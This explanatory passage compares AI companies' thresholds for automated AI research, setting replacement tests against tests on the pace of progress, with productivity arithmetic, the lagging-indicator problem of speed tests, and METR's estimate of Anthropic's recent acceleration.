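| OpenAI (Critical level) | A research agent better than people | 5 times the 2024 pace, for several months |
| Anthropic | All its research scientists and engineers | 2 times the earlier pace |
| Google DeepMind (2025 versions) | Any Google team improving AI | Substantially faster than in the past |

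AI can pass one kind of test and fail the other. AI that matched every researcher at five times the cost would pass Anthropic's replacement test, but on the same budget it would do less research than the staff it replaced. Progress could also double while people still chose every project, if AI made each researcher productive enough.

Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, and readers found an earlier version of Anthropic's policy ambiguous about the difference. The policy now includes an example in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

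Speeding up AI progress requires a disproportionately large gain in researchers' productivity. In the simple model from "How far AI research is automated now", if software supplies half of the growth in capability, a ninefold productivity gain doubles the overall pace, but OpenAI's fivefold pace requires an 81-fold gain. In this model, OpenAI's speed test therefore requires nine times the productivity gain of the other company's twofold test.

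A test based on the rate of progress also gives its warning late, because a company can measure the rate only after the progress has happened. OpenAI calls its speed test a lagging indicator for this reason. Six months at five times the 2024 pace would bring two and a half years' worth of progress before the company had to stop. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* estimates about three years and objects that OpenAI has not defined a "generational" improvement precisely enough for anyone to check. A replacement test can give an earlier warning, since a company can try a new model on research tasks before putting it to work, but the test has to cover the judgement that nobody yet knows how to score.

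Anthropic's recent progress shows how far apart the two thresholds can be. METR's central estimate is that the pace has doubled, which is right at the company's speed test, but AI is still well short of replacing its researchers. Whether Anthropic has passed the speed test depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused, and METR and Tadepalli disagree about that.
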